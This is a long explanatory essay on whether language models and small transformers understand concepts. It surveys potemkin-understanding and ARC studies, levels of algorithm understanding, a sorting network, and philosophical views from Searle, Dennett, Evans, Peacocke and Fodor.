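Mondorf and colleagues also compared the models' internal values for different tasks. The values were similar mainly for tasks that change objects in the same way, such as by recolouring, removing or moving them, and less so for tasks that share a concept the designers had in mind. The models do seem to form abstractions that hold across tasks, but not the ones ConceptARC was designed around. The researchers did not ask the models for their rules, so the study cannot show whether newer models rely on unintended rules less often than o3 did.

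### Defining a concept and failing to use it

Exams are based on the assumption that someone who can answer a few well-chosen questions about a concept understands it. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that this works for people because they misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will both define and write haikus wrongly, so asking for the definition reveals the mistake. If language models misunderstand concepts in other ways, they could pass the same exam without understanding the concept.

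To state this precisely, Mancoridis and colleagues describe an interpretation of a concept as a function $f$ that marks every possible definition or example as valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is $f^*$. A set of questions $S$ is a keystone if any person who answers all of them correctly must have the correct interpretation. A model has potemkin understanding if

$$f(x) = f^*(x)\ \text{ for all } x \in S, \quad\text{but}\quad f \neq f^*.$$

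The name comes from Potemkin villages, façades built to look like real villages. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and said so when asked.

The researchers used 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and treated a correct definition as the keystone. Seven models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. For every concept that a model had defined correctly, the researchers tested whether it could recognise examples, write an example that met certain conditions, and edit a text so that it did or did not fit the concept. The table gives the failure rates:

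| Model | Recognising (doubled) | Writing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 38% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 54% | 41% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 57% | 38% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 47% | 39% | 52% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 57% | 43% | 36% |
| Qwen2-VL (72B) | 66% | 62% | 52% |
| Overall | 55% | 40% | 40% |

A model that guesses whether something is an example will be right half the time. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore doubled the error rate for this task, so that 100 per cent corresponds to guessing. The overall figure of 55 per cent means that the models got about 27 per cent of these questions wrong.

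In a second test, a model wrote either an example or a non-example of a concept, then judged in a separate conversation whether that text was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32 per cent of cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in about 30 per cent, but two reasoning models available by early 2025, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did so in only about 2 per cent. DeepSeek-R1 was still no better than the others at editing, so a model can be consistent and still use a concept wrongly.

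### How much the failure rates mean

Mancoridis and colleagues did not measure how often people who can define a concept fail the same tasks. *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, calls this a flaw. It gives the overall failure rates as 28, 20 and 20 per cent, half those in the table. For recognising examples, the lower figure is the error rate before doubling. Mancoridis and colleagues mention doubling only for that task, so it is less clear that the other two rates should be halved. The post's author still regards the result as some evidence that language models generalise badly, and doubts that people would fail 20 to 30 per cent of the time.

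That is probably true of simple cases such as rhyme. It is less obvious for psychology, where the models had to decide whether posts from an online forum showed a particular bias, such as the sunk cost fallacy. Experts had labelled the posts, but other people who can define the sunk cost fallacy might disagree with some of the labels. Mancoridis and colleagues reply with examples of mistakes that no person who understood the concept would make. The examples show that such mistakes occur, but not what share of the total they make up.

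Some of the failures may also reflect a missing skill rather than a misunderstood concept. Many people can define a Shakespearean sonnet but could not write one in correct metre. Language models have added difficulty with rhyme and metre because they process text as tokens, which do not show how words sound. Tokenization does not explain the failures in game theory, where no concept depends on sound.

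Another objection is that a single definition is too little to count as a keystone, since teachers usually want to see students apply a formula before believing they understand it. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a stricter keystone that also required correct answers to several questions about examples. Models that passed it did only slightly better on further questions.

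Mancoridis and colleagues also devised a test that needs no human graders. A model writes new questions related to one it has answered correctly, answers them, and grades the answers. It sometimes has to give a slightly wrong answer on purpose, so that it cannot succeed by approving everything. The model's grade differed from the expected one in about 31 per cent of cases. They call the result a lower bound on potemkin understanding, because a model may also approve its own mistakes. But the test counts any slip in a calculation or in the wording of a question as a misunderstanding, so the result is a lower bound on errors of all kinds.

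### Five uses of one rule in newer models

Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), who also co-authored the ConceptARC study, combined the two lines of research in *PotARCin*. They tested five uses of the rule behind each of 400 ARC puzzles. A model had to write a program that carries out the rule, judge whether five new pairs of grids follow it, invent a new pair, repair a faulty pair, and work out which grid could have produced a given result. Each test took place in a new conversation.

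They tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K2.5. The first three got 84 to 89 per cent of the ordinary puzzles right. All five models passed far fewer puzzles when they had to succeed at every use of the rule. Gemini passed the most, 58 per cent, and MiniMax the fewest, 21 per cent. Claude and Kimi were almost level at 38 and 39 per cent, although Claude had been 24 percentage points ahead on the ordinary puzzles.

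Part of this drop comes from requiring a model to pass every test. A model that passes each of five independent tests 85 per cent of the time passes all five only 44 per cent of the time. The models did 7 to 19 percentage points better than their scores on the separate tests would predict if successes were independent, because they tended to pass all the tests on some puzzles and fail several on others. To check whether the variety of tests mattered, the researchers took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed every test. Running five different tests once each exposed a failure in 25.5 per cent of trials, modestly more than the 20.2 per cent from running one kind of test five times.

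Sometimes a model wrote a correct program for a rule and then broke the rule in another test. Its wrong answers agreed with its program only 21 per cent of the time, which the researchers describe as direct evidence of a potemkin-like failure. But the figure is low largely because an answer that breaks the rule can hardly agree with a program that follows it. It is more informative that the model made these mistakes at all. The model also could not see the program when it answered, because it had written it in another conversation.

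The models did much worse on 50 new puzzles that the researchers designed, passing all five tests on only 1 to 8 per cent of them. They also accepted between 47 and 71 per cent of the wrong solutions that people had made, either by mistake or on purpose, for these puzzles. The researchers kept a puzzle only if at least one colleague had solved it, but they did not give people the five tests, so there is no human baseline here either.

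Models have therefore caught up with people on ordinary ARC scores, but in early 2026 they still often failed to use the same rule in other ways. Most of those models ran at low reasoning effort to save money, and stronger models have appeared since. The new puzzles also do not show whether newer models would still make the mistakes with rhymes and biases that Mancoridis and colleagues found.

### Levels of understanding an algorithm

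Algorithms are a good subject for such tests because a rule can be stated exactly and anyone can check whether a model follows it. Reid and Vempala (2025), in *Does GPT Really Get It?*, define five levels of understanding an algorithm by what a person or model can do with it. Their examples use Euclid's method for the greatest common divisor, in the version that takes remainders:

| Level | Ability | Example | Answer |
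|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Execution | Get simple cases right | Greatest common divisor of 24 and 15 | 3 |
| 2. Step-by-step evaluation | Show the steps | The same for 462 and 948 | Remainders 24, 6, 0, so 6 |
| 3. Representation | Give instructions for every input | Write a program for any two whole numbers | A short loop |
| 4. Exemplification or explanation | Find an input with a given property, or explain the method to a particular audience | Which number below 55 takes the most steps when paired with 55? | 34 |
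| 5. Extrapolation or counterfactual reasoning | Work out what changes if the input or method changes | Does doubling the larger number always add divisions? | No: 3 and 2 take two divisions, 6 and 2 take one |

Reid and Vempala point out that a fixed script could reach the first three levels. A programming language's sorting routine, for example, gives correct results and could easily print its steps and its own code. The upper two levels require more than a stored procedure. To see why 34 takes the most steps with 55, one has to notice that both are in the Fibonacci sequence, where each number is the sum of the previous two. In every division except the last, the smaller number therefore goes into the larger only once, so the numbers shrink as slowly as possible.

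The researchers tested students and three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, on Euclid's method and the Ford-Fulkerson algorithm, which calculates how much can flow through a network, such as water through pipes, by adding one route at a time. They analysed the answers of 23 students who said they understood the algorithm and had completed at least half of the questions.

The students' scores fell steadily from level 1 to level 5. Doctoral students did better than undergraduates at the top two levels, as one would expect if the scale measures depth of understanding. GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored about the same as each other and better than GPT-3.5 on every question. GPT-4 scored close to the doctoral students overall but below them at level 5, and it beat the undergraduates from level 3 upwards. The samples were small, and the students may have got tired, so Reid and Vempala do not conclude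 that GPT-4 understood the algorithms better than undergraduates.

The models' scores did not follow the order of the levels. The models were nearly perfect at writing code but worse at carrying out the same algorithm on a particular input, while the students were better at carrying it out. The models probably did better at writing code because programs for famous algorithms are common in training data, whereas a new input requires a new calculation. Reid and Vempala define level 3 to include the first two levels, so a model can write a correct program and still not reach level 3.

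The models were also better at explaining than at finding examples, at least for Ford-Fulkerson, which they could explain well. One question required a network in which the algorithm adds exactly six routes. A simple answer is to connect the start to the end through six separate intermediate points. Six of the nine students given this question described such a network, and the other three did not attempt it. The models never gave a correct answer, and none of the networks the researchers checked allowed more than five routes.

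GPT-3.5 also contradicted its own calculations. It offered a counterexample to a true statement about common divisors, calculated that both sides equaled 2, and then wrote that they were unequal. GPT-4 and GPT-4o detected when their counterexamples failed, but they kept searching for others, and some of their answers ended in nonsense.

Later reasoning models can plan and check an example in writing before they answer, so the question about six routes is probably no longer hard for them. At the start of 2026, models still failed many problems in broader tests of algorithms. *AlgBench* (2026) scores models by type of algorithm instead of by level. Google's Gemini 3 Pro averaged 0.83 on algorithms that the benchmark classes as "Euclidean-structured" and 0.70 on "non-Euclidean-structured" ones, while o3 averaged 0.75 and 0.69. In machine learning, "non-Euclidean" usually refers to networks of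 connected points.

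## Whether a network that sorts understands sorting

Someone who understands sorting has a concept of order, which they can also use to check a queue, reverse a ranking or explain what is wrong with a list. The two-layer transformers of Gatmiry and colleagues are a good test case because their inputs and outputs are simple enough to show exactly which of these abilities they lack.

### Abilities behind the concept of order

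The network's only tokens are the whole numbers from 1 to $N$ and a separator. For any list, training rewards only the same numbers in increasing order.

| Ability | Example | The trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Sort a list | 8, 3, 5 becomes 3, 5, 8 | Can do this for lists like those in training |
| Tell whether a list is sorted | Is 3, 8, 5 in order? | Has no token for yes or no |
| Sort in reverse | 8, 3, 5 becomes 8, 5, 3 | Has no token for the request |
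| Sort by a new ordering | If 5 comes before 8 and 8 before 3, then 3, 5 becomes 5, 3 | Has no place for the ordering |
| Compare two items on request | Which is larger, 3 or 8? | Has no token for the question |
| Say why a list is out of order | In 3, 8, 5, the 8 is larger than the 5 but comes first | Has no words |

More training on sorted lists could never add the last five abilities, because the format doesn't allow for them. But this doesn't prove that the network lacks the concept, since someone who speaks no English couldn't answer "Is this list in order?" either and might still have a concept of order. A more informative question is how much of each ability the network's parameters already contain.

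We can use the network to check a list by writing the list after the separator and reading the probability the network gives each number. With the invented scores from the earlier one-layer example, the three probabilities for 3, 5, 8 multiply to about 0.99. For 8, 3, 5, the first number alone has a probability of about 0.0002. The parameters therefore contain the information needed to check a list, but a person has to set up the test and interpret the result.

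The network could not easily check by itself whether a list is in order. It has no position codes, so at the separator a single attention layer computes the same result for 8, 3, 5 as for 3, 5, 8. This is harmless for sorting, because every arrangement of the same numbers has the same answer, but whether a list is in order depends on the arrangement. A second layer could recover some of the order, because each position can read only from itself and earlier positions.

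Sorting in reverse needs different attention scores. Swapping the rows and columns of the score table would make the scores that favour 5 after a 3 favour 3 after a 5. The network therefore has most of the information it needs, but no part of it can make the swap. Sorting by a new ordering would be even harder, because training has fixed the order of the numbers in the parameters. If someone wrote a different ordering into the input, the network would treat it as more numbers to sort.

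Asking a network to sort two numbers is a reasonable substitute for asking it to compare them, because the smaller number should come out first. However, these networks fail abruptly when the gap between neighbouring numbers is too large. It would be odd for a person with a general concept of order to sort 16 numbers correctly but have trouble with two because they were too far apart.

Explaining a mistake may be the ability furthest from what the network does. Bubble sort finds neighbouring numbers that are in the wrong order, but next-larger lookup has no step that does this, so even a network that could output English words would need a new mechanism to explain what is wrong with 3, 8, 5.

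### The Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle's argument in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) implies that adding these abilities would make no difference if a program produced them all. Searle imagined himself locked in a room with Chinese texts, which he cannot read, and English rules for matching Chinese symbols by their shapes. People outside pass in stories and questions in Chinese. He follows the rules and passes back answers as good as a native speaker's, but he understands none of them. Since he does everything a computer does when it runs a program, Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.

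*Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room* points out that earlier arguments of this kind described a system from the outside, whereas Searle puts the reader inside it. We can do the same with sorting. Someone in a room receives cards with unfamiliar signs and has a table that gives a score for every pair of signs. At each step, they find the row for the sign they have just written and copy out the card with the highest score in that row. They return sorted lists without knowing that the signs are numbers.

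Sorting is a harder case for Searle than Chinese is. A Chinese story about a hamburger concerns something outside the room, and nothing in the rules connects the symbols with hamburgers. Order is a pattern among the signs themselves, so after enough lists, the person in the room would notice that the signs always come out in the same sequence, and could then reverse it or spot a mistake. Searle could answer that they notice this because they already have a concept of order, which the rules did not supply. This answer seems right for the small transformer, which has the table but no way to use the sequence for anything else.

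The best-known objection to the Chinese Room argument is the systems reply, which says the thought experiment focuses on the wrong agent, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*. The person is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the symbols and the scratch paper, and the whole system may understand Chinese even though the person doesn't.

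Searle answered that the person could memorise the rules and do all the work in their head. The system would then contain nothing outside the person, who still would not understand Chinese. Some defenders replied that the person would contain two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. Searle objected that the Chinese subsystem would contain only rules for which squiggle follows which. He added that if processing information were enough for understanding, stomachs would understand too.

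His answer rests on the doubtful assumption that a system cannot understand anything that the person carrying it out does not. Someone who has memorised the table of signs is sorting numbers without knowing it, so a process in a person's head can have properties that the person is unaware of. The two sides disagree about whether understanding could be one of those properties. But even if the systems reply succeeded, it would do little to show that the small transformer understands sorting, because the whole system lacks the same five abilities.

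Another reply connects the computer to a robot with a camera and arms, so that it could, for example, arrange sticks by length. Searle said that the camera would only send more symbols into the room. He also noted that anyone who makes this reply has accepted that understanding takes more than a program.

Searle accepted that machines can think, since he regarded people as machines. He thought that understanding depends on the physical powers of the brain, and that other materials might have the same powers. But he gave no test for those powers, so we cannot use his argument to determine which machines have them.

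### Competence before comprehension

In *Comment to Clatterbuck*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (2018) observed that many living things do something well without understanding it, which he called competence without comprehension. He thought this so common in nature that we should assume human-level comprehension is absent until there is evidence for it. Comprehension develops out of competence and is partial and variable even in people. Children, for example, use words before they notice that they are doing so, and come to understand them through practice.

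One of Dennett's examples is a rat that learns from a single bad experience to avoid food with a certain smell. The rat is easy to trick because it relies on the smell, even though it looks as if it has quickly updated a model of the world. Dennett called this "a cheap substitute for a more comprehending model". The single-stage sorting networks are similar, since they sort random lists of 16 numbers perfectly but fail on crowded lists.

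Dennett and Searle both accepted that understanding comes in degrees. Searle, for example, understood English better than French, and French better than German. But he held that a computer's understanding is zero, while Dennett held that understanding need not begin at a sharp point.

In *Comment on “Can memes explain the birth of comprehension?”* (2020), a later reply to a critic, Dennett tied comprehension to explaining and persuading. Some students understand a technique deeply, while others settle for using it fluently. The critic had argued that people know their own reasons so poorly that finding them is as hard as working out how the game-playing program AlphaZero chooses its moves. Dennett thought finding one's own reasons was somewhat easier, because people can keep asking themselves questions.

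By this standard, the sorting transformer has competence but almost no comprehension. It cannot explain its method or question itself, and Gatmiry and colleagues had to work out the method from outside. Fluent explanation is not enough to show comprehension either, since Claude 3.5 Haiku fluently explained a way of adding that it had not used. An explanation is evidence of comprehension only if it draws on the competence it describes.

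### Three philosophical tests

Philosophers have also proposed more specific conditions for having a concept. In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Gareth Evans argued that thoughts consist of parts that a thinker can recombine. Someone who can think that 3 is smaller than 5 must also be able to think, falsely, that 5 is smaller than 3. If they also have the concept of an even number, they must be able to think that 3 is even. Evans called this the generality constraint.

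The sorting network meets part of this condition. Some of the networks that sorted numbers up to 256 had token vectors with only 32 entries, too few for an attention head to set the scores for all 65,536 ordered pairs independently. The head has to compute each score from the two numbers' vectors, and it uses the same vector for a number in every pair that contains it, so numbers are reusable parts in this respect.

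But the network has little else to recombine. Evans's constraint covers only concepts the thinker has, so a thinker with a single relation and a few hundred numbers could satisfy it almost trivially. The network can apply its ordering only to its own tokens. Its scores also feed directly into the next output, and it has no apparent way to suppose or deny that 5 is smaller than 3. It is therefore a poor candidate for the kind of thought Evans had in mind.

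In *A Study of Concepts* (1992), Christopher Peacocke defined concepts by what someone must do to possess them. To possess the concept "and", a person must find it compelling to infer "A and B" from A and B, and to infer A from "A and B", without needing a further reason. A similar condition for "smaller than" might require a person to infer from "3 is smaller than 5" and "5 is smaller than 8" that 3 is smaller than 8.

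Researchers could test this by training a network on lists that contain 3 with 5 and 5 with 8, but never 3 with 8. If the network then sorted 3 and 8 correctly, its output would agree with the inference from the other two comparisons, but the network need not have made that inference. A network that places its numbers along a line would get the right result without it, just as kitchen scales show that one bag is lighter than another without inferring this from earlier weighings. Next-larger lookup has no step that derives one comparison from two others, so a network that uses it would fail Peacocke's condition even if it passed the test.

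Jerry Fodor rejected conditions of this kind. In *Concepts* (1998), he defended atomism, the view that most simple concepts have no internal structure. Having such a concept requires a lawlike connection between a symbol in the mind and a property in the world, but it doesn't require any particular other concept or inference. On this view, the five missing abilities are not in themselves evidence against the network. We would instead have to find an internal state that reliably responds to one number being smaller than another.

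The second attention head of a two-stage network comes fairly close to understanding sorting. It gives high scores to numbers between the last number written and an upper bound. But this order holds only among tokens, and the network would have learned a different order just as easily if the researchers had exchanged 3 and 8 in every training list. In *Exploring Early Number Abilities With Multimodal Transformers*, Hein and Diepold (2024) distinguish between numbers used as quantities, ranks and labels. The sorting network's 5 has a rank but no connection with five objects, so its internal state may track the order of tokens without tracking the sizes of numbers.

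### Testing for concepts inside a network

*Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (Lovering and Pavlick, 2022) turned some of Fodor's other requirements into experiments. Fodor held, for example, that concepts cause thoughts and behaviour, apply to things in the world, and combine into more complex concepts. The researchers tested five image networks on 18 classes of pictures, each class with an invented name. A "dax", for instance, was a horizontal row of smooth ovals, so the concept combined a layout, an outline and a shape.

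The networks did well on three of the four tests:

1. The label should depend on the features that define the class. The networks gave the right label about 98 per cent of the time. When 99 per cent of each class's training pictures had the same colour, accuracy on pictures where colour was no guide fell to about 75 per cent for networks with earlier training on other images. Guessing would give 5.6 per cent.
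2. A probe that detects "vertical" in some classes should also detect it in others. In the hardest version, where the probe had seen only one class per concept, it was right about 75 per cent of the time.
3. Deleting the layout from a network's internal values should leave the shape and outline intact. This mostly worked.
4. Deleting the layout should also stop the network from using it to label pictures. All five networks failed this test, and their accuracy on layout stayed far above chance.

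The failure suggests that the networks did not use the parts the probes had found. But Lovering and Pavlick caution that their method deleted only one direction in the networks' internal values, so the networks could have used the same information from elsewhere. They do not conclude that neural networks cannot have concepts.

Better evidence of this causal kind exists for the two-stage sorting networks. When Gatmiry and colleagues redirected the second head to a different number, the network almost always wrote that number. But this result concerns which number comes next, not a general relation of order. Lovering and Pavlick's tests don't cover such relations either. The researchers acknowledge leaving out concepts in which the order of the parts matters, as it does in "3 is smaller than 5" but not in "horizontal oval", which means the same as "an oval that is horizontal".

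### A compact algorithm as evidence

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, tie understanding more directly to mechanisms. They start from the idea that understanding something means grasping how its parts are connected, and they distinguish three levels of understanding, each with its own kind of mechanism.

The first level, conceptual understanding, means having a feature that unites different appearances of the same thing. Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet had a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that was active for descriptions in several languages and for pictures. When researchers forced the feature to ten times its usual maximum, Claude described itself as the bridge. The second level, state-of-the-world understanding, means having links between features that represent facts, such as the bridge being in San Francisco. It also includes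 keeping track of changes. For example, a network trained on Othello moves maintains a record of the board.

The third level is principled understanding, in which a compact circuit replaces many memorised facts. Beckmann and Queloz's main example is the modular addition network of Nanda and colleagues. They argue that its circuit meets the main conditions that recent philosophers have set for explanatory understanding. The circuit relies on true mathematical relations, covers many separate sums with one method, answers new ones correctly, and became simpler through training. The later dispute over the Clock and Pizza algorithms hardly affects this argument, because every account of these networks describes a compact general method.

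By the same reasoning, a two-stage sorting network seems to have principled understanding of sorting. One mechanism handles more lists than anyone could store, and it works on list lengths absent from training. But Beckmann and Queloz present the levels as a hierarchy that begins with concepts, and the sorting network hardly reaches the first level. The number 5 is always the same token, so the network has no different appearances to unite under one concept. The same is true of the modular addition network. Either principled understanding doesn't require the lower levels, or these small networks don't have it.

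An eight-digit pocket calculator can add $10^{16}$ pairs of numbers with the same small circuit for each column. The circuit relies on true facts of arithmetic and makes fewer mistakes than any trained network in the earlier sections. Yet most people would agree that a calculator does not understand addition, and Searle wrote of his car and his adding machine that "they are not in that line of business". A compact algorithm therefore cannot be enough for understanding.

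Beckmann and Queloz could reply that engineers designed the calculator's circuit, whereas the modular addition network replaced memorised sums with a rule during training. This difference is real, but relying on it raises a problem similar to the one copied networks raise for Morrison's account. If understanding depends on how a network learned, the trained network might understand addition while a network with exactly the same parameters, copied from it, does not, although both would give the same answers.

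A compact algorithm can still be evidence of understanding in a system where the two usually occur together. A child who discovers a general method for adding can usually also check sums, explain the method and notice when it doesn't apply. The method is therefore a good sign of these other abilities in people, but not in a calculator or the sorting transformer, which we know lack most of them. The same problem arose with definitions in the tests for potemkin understanding.

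### Whether breadth makes a difference

Hein and Diepold trained a single transformer on 35 number tasks from a 1973 curriculum for young children, using video demonstrations in a simulated environment with pictures and language. In some tasks, the model had to recite numbers, touch every object once, or point to the larger of two sets. Others involved written digits or arranging things in order. This model can therefore connect a digit with a quantity of objects, which the sorting transformer cannot do.

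The network learned the tasks in an order that mostly matched findings about children. Like people, it was worse at comparing numbers that were close together. These similarities make it a better model of how people handle numbers, though a network can make the same kind of mistake as a person for a different reason.

Success on many tasks doesn't show that a network has a general concept. If we gave the sorting transformer extra tokens and trained it on all six abilities in the table, it might learn six separate mechanisms. To test for a shared concept, we could use sorting examples alone to teach it that 7 now comes after 9. Someone with one concept of order would also apply the change when comparing, checking and reversing. If the network changed only how it sorts, its abilities would not share a concept. Hein and Diepold found that their model forms associations specific to each context,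 so a network that succeeds at many tasks may not use the same mechanism for all of them.

Winograd schemas, a type of language test, illustrate why the connections between answers matter. In each schema, changing one word in a sentence changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The sports car passed the mail truck because it was going faster," "it" is the car, but replacing "faster" with "slower" makes "it" the truck. Quanta Magazine's 2021 column *What Does It Mean for AI to Understand?* reports that language models had reached almost 90 per cent on 44,000 such sentences, compared with 94 per cent for people. When a follow-up study required both sentences in a pair to be right, the models did much worse than people. A model that associates sports cars with speed can get one sentence right for that reason and the other wrong.

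Large language models have far more abilities than Hein and Diepold's model, but Beckmann and Queloz warn that they run a "motley mix" of mechanisms in parallel, some general and others shortcuts or memorised text. In one line of research, models had a circuit for judging whether an argument is logically valid, but mechanisms that responded to the argument's content could override it. The models were less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises were absurd, such as that all apples are vegetations. A large language model can therefore contain a mechanism that would count as understanding and still not use it on a given question.

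A wider range of abilities strengthens the case that a network understands sorting when those abilities depend on one another and work in new combinations, because separate tricks are then a less plausible explanation. Breadth makes no difference on Searle's view and the most difference on Evans's, since each additional concept creates more combinations that the model has to handle.

### A model that proves theorems

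In 2026, language models proved theorems that had been open. For example, GPT-6 Astra proved that the small machines Papazov and colleagues extracted from trained networks work correctly for inputs of every length. This case is especially easy to compare with the sorting network because the theorems concern algorithms. The problems were not famous, but the machines were new, so the model could not have repeated a published proof about them.

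Proofs like these usually identify a condition that stays true throughout a calculation, for example that all digits written so far are correct and the machine has the right carry. For a sorting method, the condition might be that the numbers written so far are the smallest in the list, in order. The sorting transformer usually keeps this condition true as it writes, but it cannot state the condition or explain why it holds. GPT-6 Astra can produce such explanations, and its proofs cover infinitely many inputs, which is too many to test.

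Dennett would count this as a large step from competence towards comprehension, since the model gave an explanation that experts could check and accept. Evans's condition also counts in the model's favour, because writing the proofs required it to combine ideas such as a machine's state, a carry and the length of an input in ways specific to these machines. A further test would be to change a machine slightly and ask the model which steps of the proof still hold.

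Searle would reach the same verdict as for the sorting transformer, because a person in the room could follow the program and write out the proof without understanding it. One objection is that we also judge other people's understanding by what they do. Searle replied that the problem is what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know that they do. This reply keeps his position consistent, but it treats a system that can only sort and one that can prove why an algorithm works as equally lacking in understanding, so we need another idea to describe the difference between them.

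On Peacocke's account, the proof is relevant because it consists of inferences, but it matters why the model made them. The proof is stronger evidence that the model has the concept if the model accepted the steps because of their logical form than if it accepted them because similar steps are common in mathematical text. Fodor requires an internal symbol with the right connection to the property it stands for, so for him the quality of the proof would be only indirect evidence.

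Beckmann and Queloz distinguish a "crystallized" grasp of a principle, learned in training, from a "fluid" one, in which a model finds a new principle while working on a problem. In 2025, they used the ARC puzzles as their main test of fluid understanding and thought that language models usually did poorly on them. GPT-6 Astra's proofs about Papazov and colleagues' machines are better evidence of fluid understanding than anything the sorting transformer does, because the transformer's method has not changed since training ended. But Beckmann and Queloz hold that even broad success cannot show which mechanisms produced it. Papazov and colleagues checked that the proofs were correct, which does not require knowing how GPT-6 Astra found them.
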